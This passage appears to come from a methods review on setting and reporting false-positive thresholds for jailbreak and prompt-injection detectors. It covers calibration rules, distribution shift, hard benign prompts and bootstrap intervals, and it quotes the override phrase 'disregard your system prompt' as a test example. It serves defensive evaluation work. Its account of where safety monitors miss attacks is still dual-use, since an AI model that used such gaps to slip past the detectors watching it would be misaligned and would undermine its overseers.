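Their remedy is to choose a higher rank. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all benign inputs exceed. The true FPR is above 5% only if the threshold falls below q, and for that to happen at most n − k calibration scores can lie above q. The number above q follows a binomial distribution, so

P(true FPR > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k)

Tong and colleagues choose the smallest k for which this probability is at most a tolerance δ, 5% by default. With 200 inputs, the probability is 6.2% if five inputs lie above the threshold and 2.6% if four do, so k is 196. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the algorithm, with looser defaults of 10% for both α and δ.

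Angelopoulos and colleagues get nearly the same threshold by running split conformal prediction at a stricter target. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces the idea behind both methods to the tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks worked on in the early 1940s.

The extra safety lowers the average FPR, most of all in small samples:

| Calibration inputs | Inputs allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR |
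|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% |

At an FPR of 2.5%, the invented detector catches about 70% of attacks instead of 80%. The rule suits an operator who has promised to keep the FPR within a limit, but it is a poor basis for comparing published results. Two papers, one with 59 calibration inputs and the other with 10,000, could both report an FPR held to 5%, yet on average the first would be reporting detection rates at 1.7% and the second at 4.6%. The conformal rank keeps the average FPR close to the target with either number of inputs.

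Both rules fail if the calibration set is too small. The highest threshold a sorted list can offer is its largest score, so k can't exceed n. For split conformal prediction, this requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α. For the Neyman-Pearson rule, even the largest score must be safe enough, which requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. With δ at 5%, the minimum sizes are:

| Target FPR | Split conformal | Neyman-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
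| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these sizes the threshold depends on the single highest-scoring benign input, so one odd prompt can decide it. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found this problem in detectors that search a computer's records of processes, files and network connections for intrusions. Several raise an alert whenever a score exceeds the highest one in a benign validation period. With n benign validation scores, the expected false-positive rate is then 1/(n + 1), so it depends on how much validation data the developer has. When Moon and colleagues reduced the validation data for one trained detector without changing the model or the test scores, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

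### Tied scores and yes-or-no answers

Setting the threshold is simplest when no two inputs share a score. A language model asked to rate prompts with a whole number from 0 to 10 can give only eleven different scores, so many benign prompts will share a score. Suppose it rates 200 calibration prompts and gives 170 of them a 0, 1 or 2, another 24 a 3, and the last 6 a 4 or more. The 191st score, counting up from the lowest, is a 3. Flagging ratings above 3 flags 3% of the prompts, flagging ratings of 3 and above flags 15%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

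The strict rule meets the target here, with a false-positive rate of 3%. But a table that lists this classifier under "TPR at 5% FPR" puts it at a disadvantage against classifiers with finer scores, which can use the whole 5%. An implementation that flags ties instead overshoots the target, and would report a detection rate at 15% FPR under the same heading. In ranked lists of alerts, the order of ties can matter even more. For one set of intrusion detectors, Moon and colleagues counted how many top-ranked items an analyst would have to read before reaching every attack. The average ranged from 24 to about 46,600, depending only on how tied items were ordered.

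One solution is to flag some of the ties at random. In the example, flagging one in six of the prompts rated 3 adds 2 percentage points and brings the rate to 5%. This is fair for a comparison, and it amounts to drawing a straight line between two neighboring points on the ROC curve. In deployment, however, a user whose prompt ties with the threshold can resubmit it until it passes. Finer scores, such as the probability that a guard model assigns to the word "unsafe", are better where they exist.

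Repeated sampling also turns yes-or-no answers into a score. In Gradient Cuff, Hu and colleagues sample N responses to a prompt and compute the share that are refusals, which can take only N + 1 values. The second step's score is much finer, but it is exactly zero whenever slight changes to the prompt leave that share unchanged. Benign prompts tied at zero do not affect the threshold as long as the score at rank k is above zero.

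A classifier that gives a single yes-or-no answer has only one point on the ROC curve, so the cleanest comparison sets the other classifiers' thresholds to match its FPR. Lowering its own FPR to 5% means ignoring some of its flags at random, which can greatly reduce detection. Kramár and colleagues tested a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash that had an FPR of 14.1% on short harmless security questions. To bring that down to 5%, an operator would have to ignore about 65% of its flags, which would cut its detection rate on short attacks from 91.4% to 32%. The 32% reflects the lack of a score to threshold more than the model's ability to recognize attacks.

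### Detectors that combine several signals

Some detectors compute several scores and flag an input if any of them is too high. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built one with three scores for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in the words over many steps. The first score compares the probability of refusal words with that of compliant words before the model has filled in anything. The other two track how fast the model's predictions change as it fills in the response. They combined the scores because each detects some attacks poorly. The first does worse than guessing on attacks that plant text in the response template, with AUROCs between 0.15 and 0.49.

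If each of three signals flags 5% of benign inputs, the combined rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. It is 5% if the signals always fire on the same inputs and 15% if they never do. If they fire independently, it is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

Bach and colleagues avoid this by giving each signal a third of the target. The combined rate can't exceed the sum of the three rates, so it stays at or below 5% however the signals overlap, but some detection is lost when they do. With a target of 1.67% per signal and 200 calibration inputs, the conformal rank is 198 and each signal flags 1.49% of benign inputs on average. The combined rate is then 4.4% if the signals are independent, but only 1.49% if they always flag the same inputs. The stricter target per signal also raises the minimum number of calibration inputs for split conformal prediction from 19 to 59.

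Calibrating the combined detector as a whole avoids the waste. A researcher can rank each signal against a separate benign sample, use the most extreme of the three ranks as the input's score, and apply the quantile rule to that score. The resulting threshold then accounts for the overlap. The benign sample has to be separate because the proof requires the scoring rule to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration inputs.

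### Keeping the test set out of the choice

Many evaluations have no calibration set, so the researcher draws the ROC curve on the test data and reads off the TPR where the FPR is 5%. This uses the benign test inputs twice, but the bias in the TPR is mild because the attack scores aren't used to set the threshold. For the invented detector with 200 benign test inputs, the average reported TPR would be within one percentage point of the true 80%. A more serious problem is that the realized FPR is 5% by construction, so readers can't use it to judge whether the threshold would give a different rate on benign data from another source.

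The bias is larger when researchers use the attack labels in the test set to choose a model, a training stage or a threshold. Suppose a developer has seven versions of the invented detector, each with a true TPR of 80%, and reports the one with the highest TPR on 100 test attacks. Each version's measured TPR has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the seven would score about 85% on average. With an attack family of only 19 prompts, it would average about 92%. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same attacks, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

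Moon and colleagues measured this effect in intrusion detection. They inspected nine released implementations and found that four used test labels directly. Orthrus and Velox used test results to choose the checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. ThreaTrace used test results to decide which models to accept. MAGIC is the closest parallel to a fixed FPR. Its paper describes setting the threshold by the false-positive rate on benign data, but the released code picks the threshold that reaches a target detection rate on the test data.

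To measure the effect of choosing checkpoints this way, Moon and colleagues trained 40 models in each of four configurations and evaluated seven checkpoints of each model. They scored the checkpoints by attack detection precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector reaches most of the attack campaigns with few false alarms. The last column shows the result of choosing each model's checkpoint by what worked best for the other 39:

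| Detector and test host | Best checkpoint on test labels | Final checkpoint | Checkpoint chosen by the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.257 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.217 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.311 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the final checkpoint lowered the scores by 0.16 to 0.33, or by more than 40% in every row. The last column is close to the second rather than the first, so most of the gain came from picking whichever checkpoint happened to suit the test set for each model, not from some earlier stage of training being better. The better detector on each host stayed the same, so a reader could have trusted the ranking but not the scores.

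These four configurations are among the worse cases. Across 30 configurations in the same audit, the final checkpoint scored lower in 26, but the median drop was only 0.032. The test data contain few labeled attacks (one label set has just 46 targets among about 357,000 items), so a single lucky detection can change the score a lot. Luck matters less in a jailbreak test set with hundreds of attacks, though it may still have a large effect on the score for a small attack family within that set.

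Choosing a model on the calibration set causes a related problem. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone fits two models and loses the guarantee by keeping the one with the lower error on the calibration data. A version of a jailbreak classifier whose threshold came out too low by chance will catch more attacks, so a developer who compares versions after calibration will tend to pick it. With seven equally good versions, 200 calibration inputs and independent errors, the version whose threshold errs furthest on the low side has a true FPR of about 7% on average.

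The developer can avoid this by choosing the version on separate validation data and calibrating only that version. Similarly, Qian and colleagues fixed limits on the false-alarm rates in advance, chose their alarm threshold under those limits on validation streams from known attack methods, and only then tested the detector on unseen methods. When they repeated the evaluation on a second split of the data, they kept the selection rule and recalculated only the threshold.

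## Does the threshold still give 5% on other benign data?

The threshold still gives 5% if the new benign data come from the same population as the calibration data. The guarantees in the previous section depend on this. If a chatbot's users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration prompts, the guarantees no longer apply, and the false-positive rate can be well above or below 5%.

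Even a modest difference in scores has a large effect. Suppose benign prompts from a new source score higher on the invented detector by δ on average, with the same spread. With the threshold frozen at 1.645,

FPR = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ)

| Shift δ, in standard deviations | FPR at the frozen 5% threshold | FPR at the frozen 1% threshold | TPR after resetting to 5% FPR on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
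| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8.2% | 1.9% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 9.2% | 44% |

An upward shift of half a standard deviation in the benign scores multiplies the FPR by 2.5 at the 5% threshold and by 3.4 at the 1% threshold. The TPR doesn't change if the threshold stays frozen, because the attack scores haven't moved, so a researcher who measures only detection won't notice the shift. Calibrating on more prompts from the old source doesn't help, because it only narrows the Beta distribution of the true FPR on that source.

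### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds transfer from curated prompts to real ones. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, the dataset of curated instructions. They then froze the threshold and applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of what real users typed to chatbots. With four detectors and the text-improbability baseline on each of four chat models, the experiment covered 20 pairs. The realized FPRs on ToxicChat were:

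| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Text-improbability baseline | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rates are 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target. Shifts of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations would produce the same rates in the invented detector. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs had false-positive rates above 5%. The exception was again HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%.

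Some of the excess could be chance, because 200 prompts determine a threshold only roughly. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the Dolly prompts and the real-user prompts were exchangeable, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. A rough calculation gives nearly the same bound. Using the plain quantile of 200 scores as the threshold gives an average FPR of 5.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points from sampling the calibration and test prompts. The average plus 1.645 standard deviations is 8.6%, and the distribution's long upper tail raises the bound slightly. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs have FPRs above 9%, while chance alone would produce about one. Most pairs also exceed the stricter bound that Tehabsim and colleagues used to account for multiple comparisons.

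The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the gap, because when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. For MTK and the linear probe, the gap arises partly because both use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. New Dolly prompts resemble those examples and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This doesn't explain the result for the text-improbability baseline, which uses no such examples but also exceeded 5% on all four models.

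Another possible explanation is that real traffic contains attacks labeled as benign. WildChat's benign labels are assigned automatically, but removing the prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed the results little. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 19,700 WildChat prompts, read the 1,200 that had drawn a toxic response from a language model, and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3% of all the prompts collected. This check would have missed jailbreaks that didn't produce a toxic response. Mislabeling on that scale could add at most 0.3 percentage points to a measured FPR, which hardly matters at a 5% target but is three times a 0.1% target.

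Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either one, but the false-positive rate still wasn't exactly 5%. An operator without traffic of their own would therefore do better to calibrate on prompts from another service's users than on curated instructions like Dolly's.

### Detection after recalibration

When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on ToxicChat, MTK's realized FPR on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Detection fell as well. These are mean TPRs over the twelve attack families:

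| Chat model | Linear probe, Dolly threshold | Linear probe, ToxicChat threshold | GradSafe, Dolly threshold | GradSafe, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 74.4% | 41.0% |

The higher threshold moved each detector down its ROC curve but did not make the detector itself worse. The detection it lost had depended on flagging far more than 5% of real users' prompts. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the Dolly threshold had been too strict for real traffic, so recalibration lowered the threshold and raised mean TPR from 3.7% to 9.4%.

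The drop is steep for nanoGCG, an attack that searches for a suffix to make the model comply. The MTK paper reports a 95% detection rate for it at 5% FPR. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2, it caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts with the Dolly threshold, close to the reported rate, but 18 with the ToxicChat threshold. These results don't establish how the MTK paper arrived at 95%. Its main evaluation also used ToxicChat prompts, and the released code leaves out the step that sets the threshold, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not repeat it exactly.

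### Benign text that resembles attacks

A classifier can meet its target on ordinary prompts and still flag a large share of one particular kind. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested this with detectors for prompt injection, text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Their simplest trained detector weighs single words and word pairs. At its default threshold of 0.5 it happens to flag almost exactly 5% of ordinary benign prompts, but its rates on other benign text vary widely:

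| Benign text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 5.1% |
| Medical | 0% |
| Computer code | 0.4% |
| Financial | 1.2% |
| Legal, from the European Court of Human Rights | 25.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 46.2% |
| Harmless prompts written to resemble attacks | 33.2% |

The last two rows make up a set of 1,472 difficult benign prompts. Shire and Kim drew 872 of them from public collections by filtering for topics such as security and system prompts, regardless of whether any detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 using the vocabulary of attacks, but without any attempt to manipulate a model. Two annotators separately labeled a sample of 200 and disagreed only once on whether a prompt was benign, so mislabeled attacks can't account for rates this high.

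The most accurate detector on ordinary text, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but 38% of the difficult set (31% of the prompts from public collections and 48% of the written ones). Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because the detector gives many of the prompts it wrongly flags very high scores. In one training run, 32% of the difficult prompts scored above 0.9 and 63% scored below 0.1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, and the lowest FPR on the public prompts averaged 23%.

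Part of the problem is that some detectors react to individual words. A simple keyword matcher flagged none of the ordinary benign prompts in the test but 23% of the difficult ones. The word-based detector gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. *False Sense of Security* (2026) reports a similar weakness in activation probes. In controlled experiments, the probes relied more on trigger words and the form of instructions than on whether the content was harmful.

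Shire and Kim also retrained the DeBERTa detector with 419 additional harmless prompts of the difficult kind. Its FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on the written prompts but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone. Among the public prompts, the original detector flagged 37% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, but 4.7% of those from Dolly. The Dolly figure is based on only 68 prompts, and the training data included paraphrases of other Dolly prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues also found Dolly to be an easy benign set.

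### A separate threshold for each prompt

One response to such large differences between benign prompts is to stop using the same threshold for all of them. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) proposes this after testing five classifiers from five vendors, including WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. The test used paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that sound harmful. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. A default threshold is therefore a poor guide to the FPR on difficult prompts, though these rates don't estimate how often the classifiers would interrupt ordinary users.

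Punjabi's method, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, compares each incoming prompt with paraphrases of itself. If the prompt is benign and rewording has no systematic effect on the score, the original and its paraphrases are exchangeable, so the paraphrases can serve as the prompt's calibration set. The FPR then stays within the target if the prompt is flagged only when its p-value, calculated as in the previous section, is at or below the target. This works for any classifier that returns a score, but for a 5% target the classifier has to score at least 19 paraphrases of every prompt. Punjabi also offers a version based on split conformal prediction that is easier to deploy.

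The guarantee fails if paraphrasing changes scores in a consistent direction. A language model asked to reword a question about killing a stuck computer process might replace "killing" with "stopping". The original would then usually score higher than its paraphrases, and the method would flag a harmless question. Punjabi's results suggest that something like this happens. If prompts are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the p-values should be spread evenly over their possible values. The largest gap between the cumulative distribution and an even spread ranged from 13 to 28 percentage points across the five classifiers, although ties could explain some of that.

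After calibration, the classifiers still flagged 11% to 23% of benign content. Before calibration, they detected 36% to 100% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Afterwards, Llama Guard 4 detected 42% and the other four detected 10% to 14%, about what an operator could get by flagging prompts at random at the same FPR. The method compares a prompt only with its own paraphrases, so a harmful request whose paraphrases score just as high doesn't stand out. Punjabi also suggests using the method to diagnose how far a classifier's score depends on wording, and it looks better suited to that than to screening.

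### Choosing the benign set

When the threshold is set on ordinary traffic, the FPR is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier would flag in use. Piet and colleagues chose WildChat for this reason. They discarded the benign prompts that came with one of their jailbreak sources because those prompts were from internet forums devoted mostly to role-playing and world-building. But WildChat won't represent every service. A legal research tool receives far more court documents than a general chatbot does, and the word-based detector in *PIDS-Bench* would flag a quarter of those documents.

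Difficult prompts test whether a classifier can tell an attack from something that looks like one, but they make the threshold hard to interpret if a researcher mixes them into the calibration set. Suppose difficult benign prompts score 1.5 higher than ordinary ones on the invented detector, with the same spread. The result then depends on how many of them the set contains:

| Difficult prompts in the benign set | Threshold for 5% FPR overall | FPR on ordinary prompts | FPR on difficult prompts | TPR |
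|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 5.0% | 44% | 80% |
| 10% | 2.02 | 2.2% | 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 2.80 | 0.3% | 10% | 38% |
| All | 3.15 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 26% |

A paper could report any of these four TPRs as the detector's "TPR at 5% FPR".

The choice of benign data can also change which detector looks better. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR on ordinary benign text, the DeBERTa detector in *PIDS-Bench* caught 98.4% of attacks and a detector based on the smaller model DistilBERT caught 96.3%. Shire and Kim then looked for thresholds that would flag at most 5% of the difficult set. DistilBERT could still catch 79% of attacks within this limit, while DeBERTa caught less than half at every threshold that met it.

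The clearest practice is to set the threshold on ordinary traffic and report the FPR on difficult prompts separately, at the same threshold. An operator who knows the mix of prompts on their own service can then combine the two rates. If a share h of benign traffic is difficult,

overall FPR = (1 − h) × ordinary FPR + h × difficult FPR

The DeBERTa detector flags 1.2% of ordinary prompts and 31% of the public security-related ones, so its overall FPR would be 1.5% if one benign prompt in a hundred were security-related, and 5% if about one in eight were. Shire and Kim caution that their difficult set can't predict the FPR in deployment unless that share is known. Even if the overall rate is low, a security researcher would see nearly a third of their harmless security-related prompts blocked.

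### Recalibrating or freezing the threshold

A researcher who tests classifiers on several datasets can either reset the thresholds using each dataset's benign inputs or keep the original ones. Resetting them puts every classifier at the same FPR, so a difference in TPR reflects how well each one ranks attacks above that dataset's benign inputs. Keeping the original thresholds shows how the classifiers would perform for an operator who never adjusted them after installation.

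On Llama-2, with thresholds set on Dolly, the linear probe caught 95.4% of attacks on average and GradSafe caught 77.5%, but the probe also flagged 19.8% of benign ToxicChat prompts, compared with 7.8% for GradSafe. With thresholds recalibrated on ToxicChat, the probe caught 70.5% and GradSafe caught 69.7%, so most of the probe's 18-point lead came from its higher false-positive rate.

Recalibration also helps show whether the threshold is misplaced or the classifier can't separate harmful from benign inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input sets off. The detector's score is based on how often a large model accepts the next words that a smaller one proposes. Clean inputs scored differently across conversation, math, code and summarization, so a threshold set on one could be wrong for another. But inputs with the trigger scored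 far below clean inputs of all four kinds, and the paper recommends recalibrating on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each dataset.

For some detectors, no threshold keeps false positives low on new data and still catches most attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set the thresholds of prompt-injection detectors on one benign source at a time and applied them unchanged to target datasets. It then compared the results with those from thresholds reset on each target's own benign data, all at a 1% FPR. For ProtectAI-v2, benign documents in two targets scored so high that the reset threshold reached the maximum score of 1.0, and the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks in one target and 99.3% in the other.

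Operators can recalibrate too, so a frozen threshold isn't always realistic. Cisco recommends recalibrating on benign scores each time a developer retrains a detector. Otherwise, an update could change a customer's chosen block rate from about 1 request in 1,000 to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

Live traffic is rarely labeled, though, so an operator might set the threshold to flag 5% of all prompts. If 1% of the traffic were attacks, the invented detector's FPR would then be about 4.3%, close enough to the target. But attackers could weaken the detector by sending more attacks. If attacks made up 5% of the traffic, the threshold would rise until the FPR was about 1.8% and the TPR had fallen from 80% to 65%.

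Recalibrating on benign data also doesn't correct for changes in the attacks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged for the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new jailbreaks became popular. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate would not have noticed the increase.

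## How should a confidence interval for the detection rate be computed?

The method depends on whether the interval should include the error in the threshold. A measured detection rate, such as the invented detector's 80%, has sampling error from both the calibration inputs used to set the threshold and the test attacks. An operator who has already installed the threshold can use an interval based on the attacks alone. That interval can be less than half as wide as it should be for a reader who wants to know the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

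### Two bootstrap procedures

The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. It draws n scores at random, with replacement, from the n observed scores. In the new sample, some inputs appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The spread of the TPR over many such samples estimates how much the TPR would vary over new data. The classifier has to score each input only once, so thousands of redraws usually take seconds.

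The frozen-threshold bootstrap redraws only the attacks:

1. Keep the threshold τ from the original calibration set.
2. Draw n attack scores with replacement from the n attack scores in the test set.
3. Compute the share of them above τ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The recalibrating bootstrap also redraws the calibration set:

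1. Draw m scores with replacement from the m benign calibration scores.
2. Set a new threshold on them by the original rule, such as the conformal rank.
3. Draw n attack scores with replacement.
4. Compute the share of them above the new threshold.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times and take the same two percentiles.

If the researcher read the TPR off a ROC curve computed on the test data, step 1 resamples the benign test inputs instead. If the calibration data also determined part of the score, such as a mean used for scaling, the researcher has to refit that part on each resample.

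The frozen-threshold bootstrap measures how well this deployed threshold performs, while the recalibrating bootstrap measures how well the method performs when its threshold comes from a calibration sample of this size. *pROC*, a paper on a software package for ROC analysis, makes the same distinction with a clinical score. The interval for the score's sensitivity, or TPR, was 26.0% to 54.0% at a fixed threshold and 32.8% to 68.8% at a fixed 10% FPR. The fixed-FPR interval is wider (36 points versus 28), although the two settings are not quite the same point on the ROC curve.

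Both procedures keep the trained classifier fixed, so they leave out variation from retraining. Shire and Kim report that retraining moved one threshold in *PIDS-Bench* from 0.01 to 0.904. An interval for the difference between two classifiers needs a separate calculation.

### The approximate variance

Let u be the true FPR at the estimated threshold, and let R(u) be the height of the ROC curve at u. The measured TPR is R(u) plus a sampling error from the attacks, and that error has variance TPR(1 − TPR)/n_attack, as for any proportion.

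The threshold adds variation because u differs from one calibration set to the next, with a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95/n_benign. Over a short distance the ROC curve is nearly straight, so

R(u) ≈ R(0.05) + s(u − 0.05)

where s is the slope of the curve at 5% FPR. An error in u therefore moves the TPR by s times as much. The attack and benign samples are independent, so their variances add up:

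Var(TPR) ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/n_attack + s² × 0.05 × 0.95/n_benign

The slope equals the density of attack scores at the threshold divided by the density of benign scores there, because lowering the threshold slightly raises the detection rate and the false-positive rate in that ratio. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (Rufibach, 2018) gives the large-sample theorem behind the formula, which builds on a 1996 result by Hsieh and Turnbull. The theorem requires smooth score distributions and two samples whose sizes grow in a fixed ratio.

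For the invented detector, s is about 2.7. With 500 attacks and 200 calibration inputs, the attack term is 0.16/500 = 0.00032 and the threshold term is 7.3 × 0.0475/200 = 0.00174. The threshold accounts for 84% of the variance. The table gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval, in percentage points:

| Attacks | Calibration inputs | Threshold frozen | Threshold error included |
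|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | ±3.5 | ±8.9 |
| 5,000 | 200 | ±1.1 | ±8.3 |
| 500 | 1,000 | ±3.5 | ±5.1 |
| 500 | 10,000 | ±3.5 | ±3.7 |

Collecting ten times as many attacks barely reduces the error in the detection rate when the threshold is set from only 200 benign inputs. The error from setting the threshold equals the error from sampling attacks at about 1,090 benign calibration inputs, and ordinary benign prompts are usually easier to collect than attacks.

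As an interval for the TPR at exactly 5% FPR, the ±3.5-point interval would contain the true 80% in only about 56% of repeated evaluations with fresh calibration sets. The problem is worse at lower FPR targets because the ROC curve is steeper there. At 1% FPR, the invented detector's ROC slope is about 15, and the full interval is about ±21 points with 200 calibration inputs and ±10 points with 1,000.

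A researcher can estimate the slope from the TPR on either side of the target FPR. The invented detector catches 77.0% of attacks at 4% FPR and 82.5% at 6%, so the slope is about 5.5/2, or 2.75. With real data this estimate is rough, because only about 4 of 200 calibration inputs lie between those two thresholds. *Interval estimation for operating characteristic of continuous biomarkers* identifies the need for density functions as the main difficulty in calculating these intervals. The recalibrating bootstrap avoids estimating the slope, so the formula is more useful for planning sample sizes than for reporting results.

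The formula also gives a symmetric interval, but the real variation is asymmetric. With 200 calibration inputs, 95% of thresholds have a true FPR between 2.4% and 8.4%. The invented detector's TPR is 70% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one, so a threshold at the strict end lowers TPR by 10 points, while one at the lenient end raises it by only 7. Bootstrap percentiles can reproduce this asymmetry.

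### A steep ROC curve

For some attack families, the curve bends too sharply for a straight line to be useful. For adversarial-suffix attacks on Llama-2, for example, MTK's detection rate jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the realized FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. That rise in FPR is only 11 more flagged prompts, from 27 to 38, among the 500 benign test prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used. The average slope over this range is about 40, or 15 times the invented detector's.

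MTK caught 57 of the 500 attacks in this family. With the threshold held fixed, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 14%. But if the measured rates were the true ones, about 6% of calibration sets with 200 prompts would give a threshold low enough for MTK to catch the whole family. Two research groups using the same detector, attacks and calibration rule could therefore report 11% and 100%.

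Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on about 1,000 prompts, which makes such a large shift very unlikely, though smaller shifts might still change the result considerably. With a slope of 40 and 1,000 calibration inputs, the variance formula gives a TPR of 11% ± 54 points, which impossibly extends below zero. A histogram of the recalibrated TPRs is more useful here than any pair of endpoints. If attack scores are tightly bunched, the histogram may have one peak at a low TPR and another near 100%, with little in between.

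Threshold error matters only for some families. MTK on Llama-3 caught 0.2% of the suffix attacks, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe as a stable miss, unlike the Llama-2 result. When few attack scores lie near the threshold, the slope is close to zero, so a small shift in the threshold barely changes the detection rate.

When the detection rate is averaged over several families, each redraw should apply the same new threshold to all of them. A threshold that is too low raises detection in every family, so the error doesn't average out as it would if each family had its own calibration set.

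### Prompts that share a request or a template

Redrawing prompts individually is valid only if the prompts are independent. The 500 suffix attacks in the MTK release all share one request and differ mainly in their suffixes. An interval computed by redrawing these prompts individually therefore describes only how MTK would do on more suffixes of this kind for the same request, not how it would do on other requests.

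The remedy is to resample whole groups of prompts that are built on the same request. If the test set contains G requests, each redraw picks G requests with replacement and includes every prompt built on each one, as many times as that request is picked. No resampling method can estimate variation between requests from a single request. The released suffix attacks are all built on one request, so every redraw would return the same 500 prompts and the interval would have zero width.

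Tehabsim and colleagues collected the missing variation instead. They built a second set, SAA-850, which combines 850 distinct harmful requests with the released template and suffixes. MTK's detection rates hardly changed:

| Chat model | Released set, one request | SAA-850, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% |

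The low rates on three of the models therefore don't depend on which request is used. The new set still uses the released attack construction, so it can't show how much detection would vary across other templates.

Grouping can widen an interval considerably even when there are many groups. Suppose the invented detector's 500 attacks consist of 50 requests with ten versions each. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts with the same request, the 500 prompts carry as much information as

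n_eff = 500 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 91 and the frozen-threshold interval grows from ±3.5 to ±8.2 points. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the effective size is 50 and the interval is ±11.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied the same problem in face verification, where a test set contains several photographs of each person. They estimate the effective sample size directly from the groups. For G groups of equal size with detection rates pᵢ and an overall rate p, their method becomes

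V = Σ(pᵢ − p)² / G², n_eff = p(1 − p) / V

They keep n_eff at or above G and use it in the Wilson interval given below. In simulations with 50 people and five images each, intervals that treated comparisons as independent were too narrow when the system wrongly rejected 1% or 10% of matching pairs. The adjusted intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should.

When Fogliato and colleagues tested several methods on real mugshots, every method gave intervals that were too narrow at a 1% rejection rate. They suggest this may be because photographs of different people can share a camera, a background or lighting. Jailbreak prompts can have similar hidden links, for example if the same language model wrote prompts for many different requests.

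Redrawing groups also underestimates the variance. With G groups of equal size, the estimate averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance, which is 2% too low with 50 requests and 20% too low with five.

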